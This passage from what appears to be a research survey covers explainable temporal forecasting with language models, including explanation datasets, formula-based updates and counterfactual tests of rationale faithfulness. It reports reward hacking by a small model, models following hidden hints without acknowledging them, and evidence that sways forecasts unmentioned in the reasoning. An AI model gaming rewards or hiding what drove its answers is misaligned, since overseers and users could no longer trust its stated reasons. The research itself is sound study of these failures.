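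For forecasts, researchers have mostly used language models to rewrite text from a template. In *Back to the Future*, Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023) built ExpTime, an early dataset of this kind with about 26,000 examples. Each contains a question about a future event, a document describing earlier events, an answer (yes, no or unsure) and an explanation. For events that did happen, they put reasoning paths from TLogic and TimeTraveler into a template and asked ChatGPT whether the reasoning supported the prediction. If ChatGPT answered yes, they asked it to make the text more readable. If it answered no, they told it to correct the flaws so that the text reflected the correct prediction, and allowed it to bring in other facts, so the explanation could then support an answer that the original path had not justified.

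The ETR benchmark follows a similar plan. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Explainable Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built it from five temporal knowledge graphs, including ICEWS14 and GDELT, in four steps:

1. A program takes a real event and searches the preceding period for facts that connect the two parties, either directly or through one intermediary. These are the reasoning chains.
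2. A template states that the event will happen and lists the chains as reasoning steps.
3. GPT-4o turns this into a fluent paragraph. Its prompt includes the instruction "If necessary, add additional reasoning steps to clarify the logic."
4. For questions with the answer "no", the program replaces one party with another for which the database has no such event. For "unsure", it keeps the parties and the chains but replaces the relation with one that a language model classes as neither implied nor contradicted by the original. GPT-4o then explains that answer instead.

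The ICEWS14 part has 14,300 training examples and 2,100 test examples.

GPT-4o therefore knew the answer before it wrote the explanation, and its task was to make the text fit. The "yes" came from the database, and the program collected the chains simply because they connect the two parties. No forecaster had weighed the chains and concluded that the event would happen, so the reference explanation has no computation to be faithful to. GPT-4o had the role of the narrator in Wang's argument about decisions, who receives an outcome and supplies persuasive reasons for it. The "unsure" questions show this clearly, since GPT-4o received the same kind of chains between the same two parties and had to explain why they were inconclusive.

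The explanations may still be good arguments, and a person writing them would also have known the outcome. Three volunteers rated 200 examples each, and their average scores for quality and consistency were between 2.74 and 2.89 out of 3. But they judged whether the text was clear, reasonable and consistent with the chains, which is a test of plausibility. A model trained on these explanations learns to argue well for an answer, but the training examples have no bearing on whether it also learns to report how it reached that answer.

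### Training a model on the explanations

A smaller model can learn to write such texts. Shirvani-Mahdavi and Li trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 400 explanations for each of two datasets, one from Freebase and one biomedical. Gemini wrote the first versions, and its own scores and human corrections determined what went into the training data. After training, Zephyr's output was much closer to the reference explanations. On a 0-to-1 scale, its BLEU score rose from 0.48 to 0.71 for Freebase and from 0.38 to 0.55 for the biomedical graph. ROUGE, another measure, rose from 0.02 to 0.78 on the biomedical graph. The starting value is hard to reconcile with a BLEU score of 0.38, since both measures count shared words. The paper gives no human ratings of Zephyr's new sentences.

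Zephyr only explained rules. The models trained on ExpTime and ETR also produce the answer, so they are forecasters in their own right. Yuan and colleagues trained several versions of Llama 2 under the name TimeLlaMA. The best reached an F1 score of 88.4%, against 43.5% for ChatGPT. (F1 is high only if a model finds most of the cases that call for a given answer and is usually right when it gives that answer.)

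Jiang and colleagues' system, GETER, adds information that is not in words. It takes the list of numbers, or vector, for each entity and relation from the graph neural network RE-GCN. For each event in the chains, GETER joins the vectors for the subject, the relation and the object, and it does the same for the event in the question. It then averages the results and converts the average into a single artificial word, called the graph token:

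$$g = W \cdot \frac{v_q + v_1 + \dots + v_n}{n + 1}$$

Here $v_q$ stands for the question, $v_1$ to $v_n$ for the $n$ events, and $W$ is a matrix trained to give $g$ a form the language model can use. The token goes in front of the written prompt. RE-GCN has learned from a whole graph of events, so the token can carry information about the two parties that the listed events don't contain.

Jiang and colleagues report these results on ICEWS14, in per cent:

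| Model | Input | Prediction (F1) | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no extra training | question and events | 39.95 | 22.94 | 79.25 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on ETR | question only | 66.79 | 28.01 | 80.34 |
| Mistral 7B, trained on ETR | question and events | 71.18 | 38.81 | 84.02 |
| GETER with Mistral 7B | question, events and graph token | 79.08 | 40.21 | 84.65 |

A version of GETER that had the token but no written events scored 72.05 on prediction, slightly more than the version that had the events but no token. Yet the explanations can cite only the written events, because nobody can translate the token into a reason. Mistral also did surprisingly well from the question alone. The changes that turned real events into "no" and "unsure" questions may have left patterns that a model can learn without knowing what happened before.

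### What resemblance scores measure

BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that a text shares with a reference text. ROUGE-L, the version of ROUGE used for ETR, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. BERTScore uses a language model to match each word with the most similar word in the other text, so synonyms also raise the score.

Suppose the reference is "A will probably aid B because they negotiated five days ago." Replacing "five" with "fifty" leaves ten of the eleven words unchanged, so the scores stay high although the date is wrong. For the rule-based forecaster, the change would also cut the recency term from 0.30 to almost nothing. The sentence "Talks between the two countries last week make assistance likely" gives the same reason correctly but shares almost no words with the reference.

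The ETR results contain a real case of this. When Mistral was given only the question, it had no information about which events to cite. Its explanations still matched the references more closely than GPT-4o's did on BLEU and BERTScore, even though GPT-4o was given the events. GPT-4o was slightly ahead on ROUGE-L. Mistral had learned the style of the reference explanations in training. Similarly, when Yuan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on a tenth of ExpTime, its ROUGE and BERTScore results were about the same as with the full dataset.

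These scores would not test faithfulness even if the reference were perfect, because each one only compares the explanation with the reference. The same explanation would get the same score even if the forecast had come from a coin toss.

### A model that reads the graph and makes the forecast

ReaL-TG, introduced by Ding, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Self-Exploring Language Models for Explainable Link Forecasting on Temporal Graphs*, does without reference explanations entirely. They gave the model Qwen3-4B a written list of past interactions and asked which parties a given party would interact with next. They replaced all the names with numbers so the model could not draw on memories of real events. The model wrote out its reasoning before answering, and training on 1,000 questions rewarded it only for naming the right parties.

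The trained model reached an MRR of 0.552 across six datasets, compared with 0.375 before training, 0.456 for GPT-5 mini and 0.521 for Llama 3.3 70B. Ding and colleagues left out questions whose correct answers did not appear in the list of interactions, which made the task somewhat easier.

To judge the reasoning, they had GPT-4.1 mini score three things from 0 to 1:

- **Faithfulness:** what share of the statements about the graph are correct?
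- **Logical consistency:** does the reasoning hang together without contradicting itself?
- **Answer–explanation alignment:** for what share of the parties in the answer does the reasoning contain correct supporting statements?

The trained model scored 0.885, 0.880 and 0.732, up from 0.683, 0.700 and 0.653 before training. Five people rated 50 of its reasoning texts and gave similar average scores (0.885, 0.872 and 0.839).

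"Faithfulness" here means agreement with the input. If a model writes that A and B negotiated five days ago, and they did, the statement counts as faithful even if the model ignored the negotiations and picked B because its number came up often. This is a useful check on whether the stated reasons are true, but it doesn't show that they produced the answer. The alignment score comes closer to testing that. By GPT-4.1 mini's count, the reasoning lacked correct support for about a quarter of the parties that the trained model named, so something other than the stated reasons must have led the model to name some of them.

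A smaller version, with 0.6 billion parameters, often justified its forecast by stating that the future interaction was already in the list, which was impossible because the list stopped before the forecast date. Ding and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the model earned the reward without doing what its designers wanted. Yet GPT-4.1 mini gave this model slightly higher marks on all three criteria than the untrained Qwen3-4B, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the judge.

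### Faults in a sentence about aid

The aid example shows how a fluent sentence can describe a simple computation incorrectly. The first row of the table uses the military aid rule from ICEWS14 because the two rules that fired for B have only one condition each.

| Fault | Faulty sentence | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | "A country that has given another military aid will give it again." | The rule also requires a third country to declare that it intends to protect the recipient, and its confidence of 0.75 holds only with that condition. |
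| Swapped parties | "B declared an intention to aid A." | The declaration came from A. |
| Added "because" | "A will aid B because they negotiated." | The rule records that aid often follows talks, not that talks cause aid. |
| Missing confidence | "Countries that negotiate with A receive its aid." | Aid followed only 40% of such negotiations. |
| Second rule left out | "B scores 0.69 because A and B negotiated five days ago." | The negotiations alone give 0.50. |

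An explanation can use "because" only to say why the program gave a score. "B has a high score because A and B negotiated" is true, since it describes the program. "A will aid B because they negotiated" is a causal claim about two governments, and the program has no evidence for it. A language model told to write smoothly can easily turn the first sentence into the second.

### Checking a sentence against the computation

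Translating the sentence back into a rule and comparing it with the original rule can catch such faults. Published checks of this kind come from other fields. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, applied one to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 translated each rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver program tested whether the two logical versions were equivalent. According to a separate language model, the English had drifted from the original 1.4 to 2.5 times as often when the two versions still differed after attempts at repair as when they matched. Amrollahi and colleagues also mention earlier work by Karia and colleagues that starts from a logical expression, as verbalisation does, and uses that expression as the reference.

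*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses a related check on rules about who may use which resource. The system first runs fixed structural tests on each rule. It then writes the rule as a sentence, a language model compares that sentence with the original text, and any mismatch goes to a person. The comparison is necessary because a rule that names the wrong resource passes the structural tests as long as that resource exists. In the aid example, "B declared an intention to aid A" would likewise pass any test that checked only for the right names.

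ExpTime, ETR and Rule2Text relied on human raters and language-model judges and did not translate their sentences back into rules or graph paths. For a rule-based forecast, a fuller check might start with a language model's explanation, such as "B scores 0.69 because A and B negotiated five days ago."

1. **Translate it back.** A second model, which has not seen the original rule, turns the sentence into rule notation, and a program compares the result with the rules that fired. This catches swapped parties, dropped conditions and reversed rules. Here the negotiation rule matches, but no part of the sentence corresponds to the declaration rule.
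2. **Match every name, date and number.** A program looks each one up in the graph and in the computation. The countries, the date and the 0.69 are all correct, but the confidence of 0.40 is missing.
3. **Delete the cited fact and recompute the score.** Without the negotiations B still scores 0.37, so they mattered, but the sentence leaves out something else that counts in B's favour. If the score had stayed at 0.69, the negotiations would have been mere decoration.

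Measuring what the negotiation rule contributes requires deleting every fact that matches it. If A and B had also negotiated 12 days ago, deleting only the later negotiation would lead the program to use the earlier one, and the score would drop only to about 0.59.

Translating back won't catch an error if the model makes the same mistake in both directions. Suppose it writes "A promised aid to B" for a declared intention, and later translates "promised" back into "declared an intention". The rules match, but a reader will think A made a firmer commitment than it did. A failed match doesn't prove the sentence wrong either, since the mistake may be in the second translation. In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) use a program instead of a second model. It derives the possible meanings of a sentence from a hand-built grammar of English, and a solver tests whether any of them is equivalent to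 the formula. If the program cannot finish the analysis, it gives no verdict. In their tests it was almost always right when it did give one, while language-model judges and translating back did substantially worse. Their formulas have no arithmetic, so confidences and scores would still need the second step.

None of these checks reliably catches a false "because". Rule notation has no symbol for causation, so translating the sentence back into a rule drops the word. The simplest remedy is to allow causal statements only about the score, not about the countries.

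### Whether the text reports a computation

All these checks assume that the rules produced the forecast. If they did, the sentences describe a computation that anyone can repeat, and a text that passes the checks is as faithful as the rules. But if a language model produced the forecast, a sentence can match a rule perfectly even when that rule had no effect on the forecast. This is true even if the model's training examples came from a rule system. TimeLlaMA was trained on paths that TLogic had found, but it does not run TLogic's rules when it answers a new question.

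Jiang and colleagues asked two versions of Mistral whether the Australian police would "engage in material cooperation" with citizens on 16 November 2014. Both versions received the same list of events, which included arrests, accusations, appeals to the public and offers to negotiate. The version without the graph token answered no and cited the arrests and accusations as signs of conflict. GETER, the version with the token, answered yes and cited the appeals and the offers to negotiate. Jiang and colleagues take this as evidence that GETER recognised signs of cooperation that the other version had underrated.

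It may have done so, but both explanations drew on real events from the same list, and both models gave their answer before explaining it. The models differed in the graph token and the training that went with it, which neither explanation mentions. GETER's text can show that the list contained some evidence for cooperation, but not that this evidence led to the "yes", and there is no score that a reader could recompute to check.

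## Computing the forecast from written evidence and arguments

A reader cannot recompute GETER's answer from the events it cites. One response is to have a language model write down its evidence and then calculate the forecast from that evidence, much as TLogic calculates a score from the rules that fired. The forecast would then be based on the written reasons. Several recent forecasting systems are designed to do something like this, though in the best-known one the language model still produces the number itself.

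### A forecaster that keeps a list of evidence

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster (BLF), which answers yes-or-no questions by searching the web in a loop of up to ten steps. Each step works as follows:

1. The language model reads the question, the forecast date and the record of all earlier steps.
2. In a single output, it writes an updated "belief state" and chooses an action, such as a web search or a look at a table of past prices.
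3. A program carries out the action and tries to filter out anything from after the forecast date.
4. The program adds the belief state, the action and the result to the record.

The loop normally ends when the model submits a forecast. By default, BLF runs the whole process five times and averages the results.

The belief state contains a probability, a confidence level (low, medium or high), the main evidence for and against the event, and the questions still open. The model also writes a reason for each change in the probability. No program calculates the probability from the listed evidence; the model writes it the same way it writes the rest of the text. BLF is named after Bayesian updating, which revises a probability by a fixed rule as evidence arrives, but Murphy acknowledges that BLF has "no explicit likelihood" and that "the LLM does whatever it does".

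In one of the paper's examples, the model had to forecast whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025, after President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico. In one run the model started at 0.50, fell to 0.05 because such renamings usually fail, and rose to 0.65 after it found the order and learned that Google Maps had changed its label. It stayed at 0.65 through several inconclusive searches and then submitted 0.28. Murphy attributes the drop to the model combining two clues it already had: the address of the map page looked old, and the site used fixed images that somebody would have to edit by hand. The site did not make the change in time. The other four runs did not make this connection, and the average forecast was 0.57. A reader of the belief state can follow the argument about fixed images but cannot calculate 0.28 from it.

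Keeping a belief state improves some models' forecasts. Murphy compared BLF with a version that ran the same search loop without a belief state, on about 400 questions from ForecastBench. The scores use the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50.

| Model | Without belief state | Change with belief state | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
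| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.00 |

The two Gemini models gained mainly on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, where the prompt included the crowd's forecast. Murphy does not know why GPT-5.4 gained nothing. On the market questions, the belief state made the five runs agree much more closely for both Gemini models but not for GPT-5.4, so it may help by reducing variation between runs. It may also lead to better searches. Either effect could occur even if the evidence list did not determine the forecast.

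A variant of BLF relies more on the written list. It deletes the older search results and keeps only the latest belief state and the newest result, so older evidence can affect the forecast only through what the model wrote about it. On the 92 questions that both versions completed, the variant scored 75.12 and the full version 72.72, a difference that could be due to chance, so deleting the older results did no detectable harm. However, the belief state also includes the previous probability, and the model could carry that number forward while making little use of the evidence listed beside it.

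### An update that a reader can repeat

Bayes' rule does calculate a forecast from the evidence. It works with odds, meaning the probability that an event will happen divided by the probability that it won't. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence would be if the event were going to happen than if it were not. The starting odds are multiplied by every ratio in turn:

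$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times LR_1 \times LR_2 \times \dots \times LR_n$$

Suppose the central bank has cut its rate at 30% of comparable meetings, so the starting odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. A model reads the three articles and gives a ratio of 2 to the fall in inflation, 1.5 to weak hiring and 0.8 to the official's call for patience. The odds become 0.43 × 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 ≈ 1.03, and the forecast is 1.03/2.03 ≈ 0.51. Anyone can then work out what each article contributed by leaving it out:

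| Article left out | Its ratio | Forecast without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation has fallen | 2 | 0.34 |
| Hiring is weak | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Official urges patience | 0.8 | 0.56 |

These figures are exact apart from rounding, because the forecast depends only on the starting probability and the three ratios. But the effect of a ratio in percentage points depends on the probability it is applied to. A ratio of 2 raises a probability of 0.30 to 0.46 but raises 0.90 only to 0.95.

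The multiplication assumes that the articles are independent given the outcome. If inflation and hiring both fell because the economy slowed, the formula may count the slowdown twice, as noisy-OR does when two rules respond to the same summit. One remedy is to raise each ratio to a power below 1. The most accurate explicit update that Murphy tested worked best with a power of 0.35. With that power, the three articles would raise the forecast from 0.30 to only 0.37.

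The formula guarantees that the forecast follows from the ratios, but the ratios themselves still come from an unexplained judgement. The calculation does not show why the inflation article got a ratio of 2 and not 3, which would have given a forecast of 0.61. It also does not show that the ratios were based on the articles. A model that had seen the market price of 0.68 could choose ratios of 3, 2.1 and 0.8 to reach that forecast, and the price would not appear in its working.

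### Limiting the model's part in the calculation

*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) makes it harder for a model to fit its assessment of the evidence to a forecast it has already formed. The system shows the model one piece of evidence at a time, without the other evidence or the running forecast. For a multiple-choice question, the model labels how strongly that item supports each option, and a program converts the labels into likelihoods. The starting probability comes from past data where they exist, and otherwise usually from a separate request that contains no evidence. If several items repeat the same source, the program keeps only one. The program also reports how much the forecast would change without each item. The labels are still the model's judgement, and information memorised in training could affect them.

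Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) introduced AuditForecast, a method that relies less on judgement, in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*. For a question about a share price, the model chooses a standard statistical method, looks up the price and its usual volatility, and calculates a base probability. It then adds only factors that the base probability leaves out, such as political news, merges or discards any that overlap, and gives each a ratio. On 369 questions about whether a value would cross a threshold, the base probability alone had a Brier score of 0.0980, and the factors improved it to 0.0938. The news in the report therefore accounted for only a small part of the accuracy on those questions.

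Because the report lists every ratio, Cao and colleagues could audit them once the outcomes were known. They used a language model to judge the factors in GPT-5.4's share-price forecasts. It judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size, and it found overstatement much more common than understatement. News about a ceasefire with Iran drove a stock market rally in April 2026, but only about half of the forecasts for 22 April listed it as a factor, even though the model's search summaries often mentioned it. A reader can see which forecasts gave the ceasefire no ratio of its own, but it may still have influenced the ratios of other factors in those forecasts. The audit compares the ratios with later market outcomes, so it cannot show why the model chose them.

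### Arguments that a reader can dispute

A reader who thinks a ratio of 2 is too high can replace it with another number but can't enter the objection itself into the formula. Argumentation-based forecasting includes such objections. In *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, Irwin, Rago and Toni (2022) developed a version in which people or programs argue over time about a probability and propose raising or lowering it. In *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) had language models write the arguments.

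Their system turns the question into a claim, such as "The bank will cut its rate by the end of March." A model writes arguments that support or attack the claim and gives each a base score between 0 and 1. It can add a second layer of arguments about the first. The claim has its own base score, $v_0$, which is either fixed at 0.5 or estimated by the model. A fixed formula called DF-QuAD first combines the strengths on each side by noisy-OR, as TLogic does with its rules, which gives $S$ for the supporting arguments and $A$ for the attacking ones. A side with no arguments counts as 0. The formula then moves the claim's score towards 1 or 0, depending on which side is stronger:

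$$\text{strength} = \begin{cases} v_0 + (1 - v_0)(S - A) & \text{if } S \geq A \\ v_0 - v_0 (A - S) & \text{if } S < A \end{cases}$$

Suppose the claim starts at 0.5, falling inflation supports it with a strength of 0.8, and the official's caution attacks it with a strength of 0.3. The forecast is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.75. A reader objects that inflation fell only because of a temporary drop in fuel prices, and gives this objection a strength of 0.5. This lowers the strength of the inflation argument to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and the forecast to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.55, regardless of how the model would respond to the objection.

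That correction applies to only one question. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) presents a system that builds general arguments for a kind of decision and then fills in the details of each case, so people can also dispute the general arguments.

The scores have the same weakness as likelihood ratios, since the model assigns them without having to justify them. If the model also estimates $v_0$, the calculation starts from a forecast with no stated reasons. With $v_0$ at 0.7 and equally strong arguments on both sides, the result is 0.7. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) uses credibility estimates to decide which of two conflicting pieces of evidence attacks the other, but a reader may dispute those estimates too.

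Gorur and colleagues tested their system on 388 questions from Metaculus and 2,923 from Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform. The table gives the percentage of claims the system judged correctly with one layer of arguments and a fixed $v_0$ of 0.5. In half of the tests, the model also received summaries of articles from the *Guardian*.

| Model | Metaculus | Metaculus, with articles | Good Judgment Open | Good Judgment Open, with articles |
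|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66 | 69 | 67 | 61 |
| Mistral 7B | 61 | 79 | 65 | 66 |
| Gemma 7B | 76 | 80 | 73 | 72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68 | 81 | 79 | 78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 81 | 79 | 78 | 79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81 | 79 | 74 | 71 |

The articles helped most of the models on Metaculus but made little difference on Good Judgment Open. When the system used the summaries as arguments instead of having a model write new ones, accuracy on Good Judgment Open was only 49%. Gorur and colleagues also merged the arguments of different models, with mixed results. With two layers of arguments, Llama 3 scored 63% on Good Judgment Open and Mixtral 56%, but their merged arguments scored 43% when the system averaged the scores of similar ones. They suggest that second-layer arguments are often irrelevant.

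These models are small and far less capable than those of late 2026. The main results do not compare this method with asking the same models directly for an answer, so they do not show whether calculating the answer helped. They also do not show that a strength of 0.75 means a 75% chance, because accuracy measures only whether the verdict was right.

### Accuracy with and without a formula

Three of the other studies compared a calculated forecast with one the model chose after reading the evidence. The table gives Brier scores, and those for Murphy are converted from the Brier Index. The studies used different questions, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

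| Study | Model chose the number | Formula calculated it |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy, 80 questions | 0.088 | 0.117 |
| Chen and colleagues, same starting probability for both | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| Cao and colleagues, 37 events | 0.082 | 0.076 |

For the explicit updates, Murphy reused the evidence that BLF had collected. Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical each set of search results would be if the event were going to happen, and then how typical it would be if the event were not. The likelihood ratio was the first rating divided by the second, after adding 0.5 to each. The best of eight variants scored 65.73 on the Brier Index, against 70.38 for BLF and 63.08 for the starting probability alone. When Flash saw only the raw results of each search, its ratios worked best when raised to the power 0.05, which removes almost all of their effect. Asking for the ratio directly worked even less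 well, because the answers were too large and often favored the wrong outcome.

Murphy picked the power that worked best on the same 80 questions, which favoured the formula. But the formula used ratings from Flash, while most of the paper's BLF runs used the more expensive Gemini 3.1 Pro, and this difference may explain part of the gap.

The starting probability probably explains some of the disagreement between the studies. Murphy's test began its explicit updates at 0.5 wherever there was no market price. Without its starting probability, Chen and colleagues' own system did worse than an ordinary reading of the evidence (0.281 against 0.269). AuditForecast begins with a calculated probability. The method used for comparison also matters. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the model read all the evidence in one pass and was often overconfident, whereas BLF revised its forecast over several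 steps. Even so, Chen and colleagues' formula improved the Brier score for only three of five models, and their benchmark included information-seeking tasks as well as forecasts.

Cao and colleagues have stronger evidence for their system as a whole than for the formula. With GPT-5.4, AuditForecast scored 0.1225 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket, compared with 0.1342 for an ordinary search agent and 0.1494 for the market price (lower is better). But the base probability and a more focused search also contributed to that gain. In the test that isolates the formula, which covers only 37 events, the scores differed by about 0.005.

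A forecast can therefore be calculated in a checkable way without losing accuracy when there is a good starting probability and the evidence comes in a few separate pieces. The WorldAtlas question was different because the clues mattered in combination, and a method that rates them one at a time could easily miss that. Judging by Murphy's evidence, a forecaster that always uses a formula would lose a good deal of accuracy on some questions. The formula would also leave part of the forecast unexplained. Someone would still have to change the inflation article and ask the model again to find out whether the article produced the ratio of 2.

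## Testing a rationale by changing the evidence

Under the causal definition, a faithful rationale should reflect any source that changes the forecast. A tester can check this by changing the articles given to the model and asking for the forecast again. They can remove an article and check whether the reasoning changes along with the forecast, or add one and check whether the rationale refers to it when the forecast changes. Both tests change only the model's input, so they work on post-hoc explanations and don't require access to the model's internal workings.

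### Hidden hints

The best-known tests of this kind use exam questions. Turpin and others (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts in which the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B on new questions, even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning and argued for whichever answer they had picked. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

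Chen and others (2025; not the LEAP team) asked models each question with and without a hint about the answer in the prompt. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%.

Later results vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tried the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The hints included a Stanford professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, and an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer, and the models switched to it 10,276 times. They acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged the stolen answer key in 79.4%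 of cases, but the supposed earlier answer in only 35.5%.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its rate in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the new definition of acknowledgement was broader. The rate clearly depends on the definition. The main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method, which first searched for telltale words, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For the professor's opinion, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%, respectively.

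A keyword search also found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Final answers are usually much shorter, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a reader who sees only a short rationale under a forecast may miss an influence that the model acknowledged in its reasoning.

### Comparing mentions with the size of the shift

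Atanasova and others (2023) inserted a word into a question and, if the model's answer changed, checked whether its explanation mentioned the word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, found that an explanation could pass this test by repeating the whole prompt, because the test penalised only omissions. The test also ignored how far the probabilities moved. It counted a rise from 49% to 51% as an effect because the model's top answer changed, but not a rise from 1% to 49%.

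Siegel and colleagues' replacement is called the Correlational Counterfactual Test. It measures the size of each shift as the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before the change, $P$, and after it, $Q$:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|$$

For a yes-or-no forecast, the size of the shift is the change in probability. The test calculates the correlation, across many insertions, between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The score is high only when explanations mention the inserted words that affected the forecast and leave out those that didn't.

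The same calculation works for articles. Suppose the inflation article moves the central bank forecast by 0.12, the hiring article by 0.06 and the official's remarks by 0.02. A rationale that mentions inflation and hiring but not the official scores 0.80, while one that mentions hiring and the official but not inflation scores −0.92. Three articles are far too few for a reliable correlation, so a real test would pool many questions.

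Siegel and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2. These are the results for the largest, with 70 billion parameters, when it explained its answer after giving it:

| Task | Influential words left out (older test) | Correlation (new test) |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Multiple-choice common sense | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| Which sentence defies common sense? | 70.0% | 0.172 |

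The explanations for the multiple-choice questions scored best on the older test and worst on the new one. They repeated large parts of the question, so they mentioned nearly everything in it, whether or not it had affected the model's answer.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) records only whether the answer changed, instead of the size of the shift, and finds that this predicts most of the variation in the original score. This simpler measure suits exam questions better than forecasts. It would miss the effect of an article that moves a forecast from 0.90 to 0.60, which is a large change but leaves "yes" as the more likely outcome.

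### A forecaster that answers in its own words

Sarfati and colleagues applied both kinds of change to news articles. Their small model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is the open model Qwen3-8B with further training in forecasting. The rates below may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

The questions come from OpenForesight, a collection introduced in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025). A language model wrote them from dated news articles, up to three per article. One question asks where the first court hearing will be held for a rapper charged with a terror offence. The correct answer is Westminster Magistrates' Court.

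The forecaster gives a short answer in its own words and a probability that the answer is correct. It is right about 37% of the time, while its stated confidence averages near 50%. It is right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles contain the correct answer, compared with 26% to 33% when they don't. An article can therefore be decisive simply because it names the court.

This format creates a problem for any test based on the stated probability. Suppose the model names Westminster Magistrates' Court with a confidence of 0.60, then names the Old Bailey with the same confidence when one article is removed. The measured shift is zero even though the forecast has changed completely.

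### Removing one article

Sarfati and colleagues took the 354 questions that had at least one article and, for each article, built a version of the prompt with only that article removed. This gave 1,303 question-article pairs. They ran each new prompt and each original prompt three times through the same process, then compared the average probabilities.

They also measured how much the reasoning changed. The model chooses its words partly at random, so its reasoning differs between runs even when the prompt stays the same. To allow for this, they compared the three original texts with one another and then with the texts written without the article:

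$$\text{change} = \text{similarity among originals} - \text{similarity of originals to new texts}$$

A positive result means that removing the article changed the reasoning more than an ordinary repeat run would.

The change in the reasoning was only weakly related to the change in the forecast. The Spearman correlation, which compares the rankings of two quantities, was about 0.22. Removing the article moved the stated probability by more than 0.05 in 460 pairs. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning did not change beyond the usual variation. Sarfati and colleagues call this stealth influence.

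### Adding a misleading article

For the opposite test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. Claude Sonnet also judged whether the forecaster mentioned the article in its reasoning and how the forecaster treated it.

| | Reasoning mentions the article | Reasoning does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast adopts the misleading evidence | 81.2% | 2.5% |
| Forecast resists it | 14.7% | 1.6% |

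The forecaster readily adopted the false evidence but usually cited the article it came from. It failed to cite the article on only 12 questions, or 2.9% of those where it adopted the evidence. These figures count the article as cited on a question if any of the three runs cited it. Among individual runs that adopted the evidence, 3.8% did not cite the article, and this is the better figure for a reader who sees only one rationale.

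Newer models are just as open about the evidence behind their forecasts. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) placed a fabricated article among the news given to Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash. In forecasts based on a single search, 95% of the rationales gave the invented event as the reason and about 6% questioned whether it was real.

Zhang and Stadie also checked how much of the effect came from the false claim itself. On stock market questions, the fabricated article changed 64% of decisions, while a genuine article in the same position changed 22%. When they ran the system again without any added article, 17% of the forecasts that had opposed the fabricated article's direction switched sides. Sarfati and colleagues compared prompts with and without the misleading article but did not try a neutral article, so their result may partly reflect the effect of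 adding any article.

### Why removal produces more silence

The 23% and the 2.9% measure different things, and Sarfati and colleagues warn against comparing them directly.

| | Removing an article | Adding an article |
|---|---|---|
| Cases counted | 460 question–article pairs with a shift above 0.05 | 409 questions where the model adopted the evidence |
| Counts as silence | Reasoning changes no more than between repeat runs | No run mentions the article |
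| Type of article | Any article in the original prompt | One written to mislead |

Some difference is to be expected. A misleading article gives the model a striking new claim that conflicts with the other evidence, which the model can easily discuss in its reasoning. After a removal, the model receives only the remaining articles, with no indication that one is missing, so it cannot write that its confidence has fallen because a report has disappeared. The only sign will be a difference between the reasoning written with the article and the reasoning written without it, and this may be small if the article supplied a single sentence of the original.

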